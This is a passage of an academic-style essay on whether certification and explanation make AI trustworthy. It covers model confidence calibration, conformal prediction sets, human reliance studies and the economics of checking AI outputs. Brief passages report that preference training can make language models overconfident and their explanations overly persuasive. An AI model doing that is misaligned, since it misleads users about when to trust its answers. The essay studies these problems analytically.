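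Kim and colleagues' main experiment also gave participants a single fixed response, whereas most people can question a chatbot. Their think-aloud study allowed questions. In the first round, participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 cases where its first answer was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. The researchers then suggested ways to probe the answers, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was mistaken. Participants' final answers stayed the same in 44 of the 47 cases. This is weak evidence about how often questioning works, because the study had only 16 participants, but it gives little reason to expect that asking a chatbot for more explanation will reveal its mistakes.

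## Whether certification and explanation are each needed, and together enough

If explanations often lead people to accept wrong answers along with right ones, one can fairly ask why anyone should require them. The equals sign in Huang and colleagues' formula, "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation", implies that users need both certification and explanation, and that the two together are enough. But their wording, that a user can trust a system *if* it has both, means only that the two are enough.

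The formula therefore combines three claims, and each could fail on its own:

- **Certification is necessary.** One case of warranted trust in an uncertified system would refute this.
- **Explanation is necessary.** One case of warranted trust in an unexplained system would refute this.
- **The two together are sufficient.** One certified and explained system that users should not trust would refute this.

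### Explained but untested

The best argument for certification is that reasons alone cannot show how often a network is right, so someone has to collect evidence of its accuracy. The same is true of an investment adviser who gives a clear reason for every recommendation but has never shown anyone her results. A client who hands over his savings can judge her only by how well she explains herself.

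Doctors have often had plausible explanations for treatments that did not work. Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) gives several examples. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed lung cancer more often than the control group, and the trial stopped early.

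The claim is too strong, though, if "certification" means approval by an authority. Someone who asks a network for two factors of 8,051 can multiply them and needs no certificate. A dermatologist could gather her own evidence by following up every lesion her network assessed. But to be 95% confident that the network misses fewer than 1% of cancers, she would have to see it catch about 300 in a row. If 4% of lesions are cancers, that means following up about 7,500 lesions. Few clinicians could do this alone, so in practice somebody has to pool the results. Users who cannot check an output need evidence of performance, but it doesn't have to come from a regulator.

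### Tested but unexplained

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. If patients were right to trust these drugs, explanation is not always necessary.

London bases an argument about medical AI on this. He says people expect experts to explain themselves because they have in mind fields such as structural engineering, where the relevant causes are well understood and an engineer can say why a bridge will hold. Causes in medicine are far less well understood, so the results of careful tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. Doctors' judgements about individual patients are also often as opaque as a network's.

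London adds that networks learn associations, which may not be causal. One system linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with a higher chance of returning to hospital. Knowing this doesn't tell a doctor how to keep the patient out of hospital. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because, if an explanation offers so little, choosing a less accurate system to get one will harm patients for no clear benefit.

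His alternative is to approve each system for specific tasks, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would test the system on data from varied settings, then compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health. A common objection is that doctors might make better use of a less accurate system if they understood it. A trial of doctors working with each system would show whether they do.

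*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes a similar recommendation, based on the weaknesses of current methods. In the absence of suitable explanations, it favours rigorous internal validation (tests on new cases from the same source as the training data) and external validation (tests on cases from elsewhere). It cautions against requiring explainability for clinical use. According to MIT News, a study Ghassemi co-wrote found that explanation techniques can describe in broad terms how a system works but are unreliable for individual decisions. This seriously limits their use to a dermatologist, who has to make a decision about one patient.

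This second argument depends on the state of the technology, so better methods could overturn it. London's argument would hold even if explanations were perfectly faithful, because accurately describing associations does not establish causes.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, ask how scientists can be justified in believing the results of computer simulations. A simulation can involve too many steps for a person to check. If justification required checking every step, nobody could be justified in believing the results of such a simulation.

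They borrow an answer from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In his theory, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The believer need not know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek drop that last allowance. In their version, computational reliabilism, researchers must have reasons to consider the simulation reliable, which can come from four sources:

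- **Verification and validation:** checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations.
- **Robustness analysis:** checks that differently built models give the same result. Two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak, although their estimates of how many people it would affect differed by 5–10%.
- **A history of successes and failures** with the same techniques.
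- **Expert knowledge,** which they consider a weak source when it stands alone.

The list does not include explaining individual results. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the theory to medical AI and concludes that reliability can justify trust without transparency.

Some of these sources are weaker for neural networks than for simulations. A simulation usually implements equations that scientists already had, so they can verify the program against them. They can't verify a network that detects melanomas this way, because no equation defines a melanoma. Robustness analysis is also less reassuring if all the networks learned from the same photographs, because they may share the same fault.

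A harder problem is deciding what counts as "the process". A network might be 95% accurate on all photographs, 99% on sharp ones and 70% on blurred ones. All three figures describe its reliability, but a dermatologist looking at a blurred photograph should use the 70% figure. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects any theory that bases trust in a result on the record of the process that produced it. The methods that establish reliability must also be reliable themselves, and Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

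### What tests leave out

The unexplained drug can also support the case for explanation. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) cite the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's idea of "intellectual debt", which builds up when people accept answers without understanding them. A drug with an unknown mechanism may be safe alone but dangerous when combined with another. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs, and trials rarely cover them all. A pharmacologist who understands the mechanisms can predict some of the dangerous pairs. Nussberger and colleagues expect similar problems when AI systems interact, such as when one diagnoses patients and another decides who gets a scarce treatment.

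But understanding how a drug works is more like understanding a whole network than explaining one output. Few doctors could say why a drug worked for one patient and failed for another. The analogy with drugs therefore supports research into how networks work more than it supports showing users an explanation with every output.

Explanations can also reveal faults that a test would miss. London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die more accurately than the alternatives did. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, which was true because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could go home, it might have withheld the care that kept these patients alive. Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model whose handling of asthma they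 could see and correct.

London replies that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision that nobody had tested. He is right about the network, but someone still had to notice that its prediction didn't fit the decision. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction about asthma. A trial that sent patients home could have exposed the danger, but some of them would have died. Reading the model was an easier and safer way to find it.

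Tests and explanations can also work together. A University of Washington team studied networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but had learned shortcuts, such as text markers on the images. External validation revealed a fault when the networks did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and explanation methods helped to identify it. The health journalist Pearson reports that the team considers explainable AI essential for using such models safely. *Clinical deployment environments* (2022) also recommends that developers, hospitals and auditors use explanation methods to find faults, while accepting that these methods cannot establish whether a model's recommendation is correct in a particular case.

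### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding. She recommends using models that people can read directly instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, she argues, because it would then be the same as the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%.

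One of her example models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. The model is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use and whose formula is secret.

Rudin also argues that people who can read a model will find errors in it and in its data, and can then improve both. The Next Web (2020) quotes her as saying that in such cases "more interpretability leads to better overall accuracy, not worse."

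London and Rudin disagree less than their conclusions suggest. London objects to giving up accuracy, and Rudin says people often don't have to. Whether accuracy suffers depends on the task. Defendants' records contain a few meaningful facts, such as age and number of offences, and a short set of rules can use most of the information in them. A photograph of a mole contains thousands of pixel values that mean nothing individually, so a readable model is much harder to build. If a readable model is equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box.

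### Reasons owed to the person affected

A refused loan applicant may want an explanation even if the bank's network never makes mistakes, so that he knows whether he can challenge the decision and what he could change. Huang and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection law as a source of a "right to explanation". *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* (2022) discusses a similar right in Brazil, and suggests that an explanation could, for instance, identify the main factors or the factor that decided the result, without describing the whole system.

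Some critics of explainability in medicine accept this argument outside medicine. Pearson quotes a *Science* article in which Babic and colleagues call the enthusiasm for explainable AI in health care "likely overstated". But in some other contexts, they would accept a less accurate system as "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

Human decision-makers can be opaque too. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) agrees that people rationalise their decisions afterwards, but points out that a patient can at least question a doctor about the parts that matter to her. A doctor can also be held responsible, whereas an opaque AI system is not accountable to anyone, however good its record. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, raises this problem for research, where scientists normally depend on colleagues who are accountable for their work.

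These arguments show that institutions owe people reasons, but not that users need reasons before they can expect an output to be right. Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract can accommodate both points, because explanation is necessary for only some contracts. If a patient trusts a network only to detect cancer, results from testing the network can warrant her trust. But if an applicant trusts a bank to treat him fairly and let him contest its decision, accuracy figures aren't enough, and he needs an explanation too.

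### What the public would give up

Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In representative samples from both countries, people were asked how important it was for an AI to be explainable even if it performed accurately, and their ratings averaged about 3.7 out of 5. They cared more about explainability when the stakes were high, or when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines. Their ratings barely fell as the AI's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%.

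Two of the studies then had participants choose by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they preferred accuracy, and somewhat more so when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same situations in which they had said explanations mattered most.

The preference was weak, with average answers only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. The slider may also have biased answers towards accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well anyone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have had a similar effect.

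In British citizens' juries, 86–92% of jurors preferred the more accurate system in health care, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026). Outside health care, for example in criminal justice, they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making*, the report on the juries, those who favoured explainability wanted people to be able to improve their prospects and to correct biases in the system, much the same reasons a refused loan applicant would give.

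*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of how much different features affect people's preferences between systems. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 situations it examined. One of the studies, a German survey on skin cancer, seems to contradict the juries. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of people's preferences between diagnostic systems and accuracy for only 20.6%. But these percentages depend on the options on offer. If the systems differ by only a few points in accuracy, while one is fully explained and another not at all, explainability will look more important.

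People's preferences do not determine what warrants trust, but they matter when a government decides whether to require explanations. They suggest that hospitals and courts should have different rules.

### Explanations as evidence for certifiers

A certifier could use explanations to decide whether a network should pass, so certification and explanation may not be the separate pieces of evidence that the plus sign in the formula suggests. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland about this possibility.

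Several of the experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed had used explanation methods to find errors in networks during development. Some therefore wanted certifiers to use these methods alongside tests and formal verification. Others expected them to add little, because the methods are unstable and can give conflicting explanations of the same output. Almost all the experts doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability. Because the researchers recruited through their own contacts, the interviews are better evidence of what the problems are than of how many experts hold each view.

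Two interviewees described a problem with the certification process. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements, but they assume that the evidence is correct. This assumption is risky for explanations, because a dishonest manufacturer can make a network's explanations show almost anything, and an honest one may unknowingly submit a wrong explanation.

Explanations give a certifier stronger reasons to reject a network than to approve it. Suppose one network in five relies on a shortcut, and an explanation method reveals half of these shortcuts and never raises a false alarm. If the method reveals a shortcut, the certifier knows the network is faulty, but if it reveals nothing, the chance of a hidden shortcut falls only from 20% to 11%.

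### Certified, explained and still unsafe to trust

Certification and explanation are most plausibly sufficient for aircraft, because the requirements are close to what passengers care about and manufacturers test aircraft under the conditions they will fly in. If a network's certificate covers everything that matters to the user, and someone can explain any surprising output, it is hard to see what else the user could want.

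The pneumonia network shows that certification and explanation together may not be enough. Suppose an authority had certified that the network predicted deaths accurately, and suppose each prediction came with a faithful explanation, such as "asthma lowers the risk". Both the certificate and the explanation would be true. A doctor who relied on them to send an asthmatic patient home could still kill the patient, because accuracy in predicting deaths was the wrong property to certify for that decision.

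People can also use a system on a population it wasn't tested on. The network from the earlier example flags 95% of cancers and 20% of harmless lesions in a clinic for suspicious moles. Suppose a company offers it to the general public, where cancer is ten times rarer. Even if both rates stay the same, a flagged lesion is now much less likely to be cancer.

| Per 10,000 lesions | Clinic | General public |
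|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 400 | 40 |
| Cancers flagged | 380 | 38 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 1,920 | 1,992 |
| Chance that a flagged lesion is cancer | 17% | 2% |

The explanation would not reveal this. It might correctly highlight the same irregular edge in both settings, although the edge is much weaker evidence of cancer in the second. In practice, the two rates would probably change too, for example if the new users had different skin tones or worse cameras.

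A defender of the formula could reply that these systems did not have the right certificates. A proper certificate would name the decision and the population, as London recommends, and would be valid only for them. This is good advice for certifiers, but it doesn't support the formula's claim that explanation is also needed. If "certified" comes to mean "shown to be reliable for whatever the user is doing", certification is sufficient by definition and explanation is unnecessary.

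### The chance that this output is right

Even a certificate for the right decision and population usually gives only an average accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 lesions correctly. It might be right 90% of the time on every kind of lesion, or 99% of the time on 80 of the lesions and 54% on the other 20. The certificate would be the same in both cases. In the second case, a dermatologist who knew which 20 outputs were doubtful could concentrate on those and accept the rest almost without question.

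An explanation doesn't reliably identify them either. It may show her that the network relied on an irregular edge, but not how often the network is right when it does so.

The formula therefore lacks an estimate of how likely each output is to be right. Fresz and colleagues' interviewees expected estimates of a network's uncertainty to matter more to certification than explanations. A dermatologist who saw "99%" beside one reading and "54%" beside the next would know which lesion to examine again, provided those percentages roughly matched how often the network was right.

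## Confidence that matches accuracy

A network's confidence is its estimate of the chance that an output is right. A dermatologist can use this figure without knowing how the network works, but whether it helps her depends on its calibration and discrimination.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on 50 days of the year. If it rains on 38 of those days (76%), the forecasts are about right. If it rains on only 20 (40%), the forecast percentages are too high to be taken literally.

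Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 with 90% confidence and 100 with 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 28 | 18 points |
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 42 | 2 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 10 percentage points, and the model is overconfident, mostly when its confidence is highest.

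To measure discrimination, researchers pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting each tie as half. This share is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for none. The 130 right and 70 wrong answers make 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 3,024 of them and ties in 4,452, so the AUC is 0.58, a little better than chance.

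A user who kept a record of these answers could learn to read "90%" as 72% and "60%" as 58%. The calibration error would drop to zero, but the AUC would still be 0.58, because relabelling doesn't change which answers are given the higher confidence. Poor calibration is therefore much easier to fix than poor discrimination.

A model that gives every answer 75% confidence, and is right 75% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But someone with time to check only 20 of its 100 answers would have to pick them at random, and would find five of the 25 mistakes on average. Suppose a second model also gets 75 answers right, but gives 60 answers 95% confidence (57 right) and the other 40 answers 45% confidence (18 right). It is equally well calibrated, and a user who checked 20 of the low-confidence answers would find about 11 mistakes.

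### Where to find a language model's confidence

An image classifier outputs a probability for each label, though these probabilities are often too high. A language model outputs text, so researchers have to estimate its confidence in some other way.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it calculates for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, researchers read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 100%. If they are 45%, 27%, 9% and 9%, the model's confidence in A is 45/90, or 50%. For a short written answer, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both versions. However, many companies don't give outsiders these probabilities.

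Anyone can instead ask a model to state its confidence as a number. The model generates this number as text, so it may partly reflect the question's wording, and Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that it is less accurate than token probabilities. A third approach is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. This takes more computation, and if the model makes the same mistake every time, the agreement will look like high confidence.

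Training on human preferences can damage calibration. A language model first learns to predict text, which rewards accurate probabilities. If a word follows a phrase 60% of the time, the best prediction is 60%. Developers then train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer the more common of two answers, this training can push its probability from 60% towards 100%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such training distorts models' internal probabilities.

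Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested, why models write overly convincing explanations. Models may learn to do this because raters like long and detailed explanations. Also, once a model has output an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

### How well current models do

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. They graded the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would average 0.1875.

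Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, scored 0.367. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually gave their answers to these questions 25% confidence, but they were right more often than that.

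The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so ranking models by it does not measure calibration alone. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence would score 0.0475, less than half the best score in the test (lower is better), even though its stated confidence would not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Confidence is much less reliable on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give its estimate for each. They excluded 13, mostly because somebody had already solved them or their wording was faulty. The model then tried the other 87.

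| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's stated chances implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. It still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to try the problems with the highest stated chances first.

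Some of this overconfidence comes from choosing problems because their estimated chances of success were high, which tends to select overestimates. The AUC is also uncertain because it depends on only nine successes, five of which came from two groups of closely related problems. Predicting whether one will find a proof is also harder than judging an answer one already has.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUCs for ordinary factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 across many models and methods. AUCs in this range are useful but leave a lot of overlap between right and wrong answers. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also withhold more than half of its right answers.

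These measures all work only when someone can mark an answer right or wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that they miss much of what matters when a model works as an agent, because an agent must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence or ask for help.

### Sets of labels with a chosen success rate

Conformal prediction, which Gammerman, Vovk and their research group developed in the 1990s, turns unreliable confidence figures into a guarantee. Instead of one label, the user gets a set of labels that contains the right one at a rate chosen in advance. For a network that diagnoses skin conditions and a rate of 90%, it could work like this:

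1. Collect 99 photographs with confirmed diagnoses that the network did not see in training.
2. Give each photograph a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true diagnosis. If the network gave the truth 80%, the score is 0.2.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n photographs and an accepted error rate α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the threshold is 0.85.
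4. For a new photograph, include every diagnosis whose score is no higher than 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the network gives melanoma 96%, the set contains only melanoma. If it gives a harmless mole 50%, melanoma 28%, seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth) 16% and everything else 6%, the set contains the first three. A larger set therefore signals more uncertainty.

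The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99. Before anyone looks, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds however bad the network is, but a bad network will produce large sets. Bellotti and Zhao point out that at a rate of 100%, every set would have to include every possible label.

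A proof of robustness covers every input in a region, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over cases. If 900 of 1,000 photographs are sharp and 100 are blurred, the sets could contain the correct label for 94% of the sharp ones and only 54% of the blurred ones, and still achieve 90% overall. Bellotti and Zhao say that a patient whose set contains diseases B and D has one of the two with 95% probability. Strictly, the 95% is the method's success rate over many patients, and this patient's chance could be higher or lower.

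The guarantee also fails when the data change. If a hospital bought a new camera or started to see younger patients, the old scores would no longer indicate what to expect. Someone would have to collect new photographs with confirmed diagnoses and recalculate the threshold.

### Whether the sets help people decide

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying emotions in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some people had no help, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw conformal sets, which contained the correct label about as often as the three-label lists but averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 labels. People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three labels on all three tasks.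 On the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for people with three labels.

However, the model's single best guess was right 67.2% of the time on emotions, so people would have done better by always accepting it. The same was true of names. People with sets beat the model only on the photographs.

The comparison with three labels also gave conformal sets an advantage. Cresswell and colleagues did not show which of the three labels the model ranked as most likely, whereas a conformal set with one label shows the model's top prediction. People gained most from these single-label sets.

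Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, ran a more demanding comparison, with 600 people and 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw either no predictions, the model's top label with its probability, its top ten with probabilities, or a conformal set. On ordinary images, sets did no better than the other predictions and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images that the researchers had degraded with blur, frost or snow, where the model's probabilities were less reliable. Such changes can break the conformal guarantee, but here the sets mostly grew large enough to still include the correct label. Large sets are a problem in themselves, though, and even among ordinary images, about one set in 20 contained more than 60 labels.

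Conformal sets can also contain labels that an expert would rule out. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets for images of cervical cells with labels from several experts. The sets reliably included the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the best use of a prediction set "underdefined". A dermatologist whose set contains melanoma and a harmless mole cannot tell from it which is more likely, and she may know things about the patient that the network doesn't. One solution is to make people choose from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) found, in a study of 2,751 people, that this produced better results than letting them choose any label. But when the set omits the correct label, people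 have to choose a wrong one, even if they would have been right on their own. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to limit how often this harm occurs, with some loss of average accuracy.

### What readers infer from an answer

Most people who use a chatbot have to judge its confidence from its prose, because they see neither a set of possible answers nor a percentage. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 Americans could do this. Participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, with the models' usual explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

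| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but little of this information reached the readers. Readers' estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the models. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%. Readers would probably overestimate less on an ordinary mix of questions, but the choice of questions doesn't explain why they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

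In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

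These phrases moved readers' estimates in the right direction. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, and found that readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. But readers' own answers did not improve. They knew which of the model's answers to doubt but didn't know what to answer instead. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

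Designers who express confidence in words also need to know how people interpret those words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Few writers would expect a 28-point difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each comes from only about 25 judgements.

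### Good and bad confidence labels

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence is wrong. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles. On eight puzzles, its confidence was high when it was right or low when it was wrong. On seven, its confidence was high when it was wrong or low when it was right. On the other five, its confidence was medium.

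| | Confidence matched correctness | Confidence was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right | 65% | 14% |
| Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong | 88% | 68% |

The last two rows, derived from odds that Fregosi and colleagues report, correspond to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both were higher when the confidence matched accuracy. Labels can therefore make people accept more right advice and less wrong advice at the same time, which explanations mostly failed to do.

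Real systems are unlikely to produce gains this large. Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but the labels were high for every right answer and low for every wrong one, so they also discriminated perfectly between the two. Current models are far from doing that. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may also have contributed to the gains.

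The reversed labels are the more worrying result. With eight matches and seven reversals, participants could learn almost nothing from the confidence labels about whether the AI was right, but they followed them anyway. Nobody had told them how reliable the labels were, and they had little opportunity to find out during the experiment.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and everyone could search the internet. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while for another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

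| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and their accuracy rose by about nine points. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system again, and even they did no better than people without the AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet instead.

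Expressing doubt helped here but did not improve people's answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because participants here could search for information themselves. In the first-person group, participants said they had done their own search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. Most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only their own limited knowledge to rely on.

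Kim and colleagues assigned the phrases at random to right and wrong answers, so they gave no information about which answers were right. The phrases worked by making people more cautious. In the first-person group, an expression of doubt raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right more than about 74% of the time, doubt expressed at random would make them less accurate, and the phrases would help only if they appeared mainly beside wrong answers.

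## What brings reliance closer to the right level

The expressions of doubt that Kim and colleagues tested made people more cautious about both right and wrong answers. Extra caution is an improvement only if the errors it prevents outweigh the added checking and the good advice that people reject. Before comparing the designs researchers have tried, it helps to work out how much checking a sensible user would do.

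### When checking pays

Let p be the chance that an output is right, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of a check. Someone who accepts the output unchecked loses (1 − p) × L on average. If a check catches every error, it pays to check when

(1 − p) × L > c

If accepting a wrong output costs L = €200 and checking costs c = €5, a user should check an AI that is right 95% of the time, because accepting an output unchecked costs her €10 on average. If the AI is right 98% of the time, accepting costs only €4 on average, which is less than the check. The two costs are equal when the AI is right 97.5% of the time.

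| Per 1,000 outputs | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 50 | 20 |
| Cost of accepting everything | €10,000 | €4,000 |
| Cost of checking everything | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Cheaper policy | Check | Accept |
| Errors that get past the user | 0 | 20 |

The better AI cuts the user's costs from €5,000 to €4,000. But she now misses 20 errors, whereas she would have caught all 50 of the worse AI's errors. As in the maze example, a sensible user stops checking once the AI is accurate enough.

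She will stop checking sooner if somebody else bears part of the loss. If a customer bears €150 of the €200 and she counts only her own €50, she stops once the AI is right 90% of the time. She will also stop sooner if her checks miss errors. A check that catches half of the errors prevents half as much loss, which lowers the switching point from 97.5% to 95%.

A user who can tell doubtful outputs from safe ones can check only the doubtful ones, which is better than checking all or none. Suppose the AI that is right 98% of the time is right on 99% of 900 easy cases and 89% of 100 hard ones. Checking only the hard cases costs €500 and leaves nine errors, which cost €1,800. The total is €2,300, compared with €4,000 if she accepted everything. A remedy that only raises or lowers her overall trust in the AI cannot achieve this saving.

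### Answering first, or waiting

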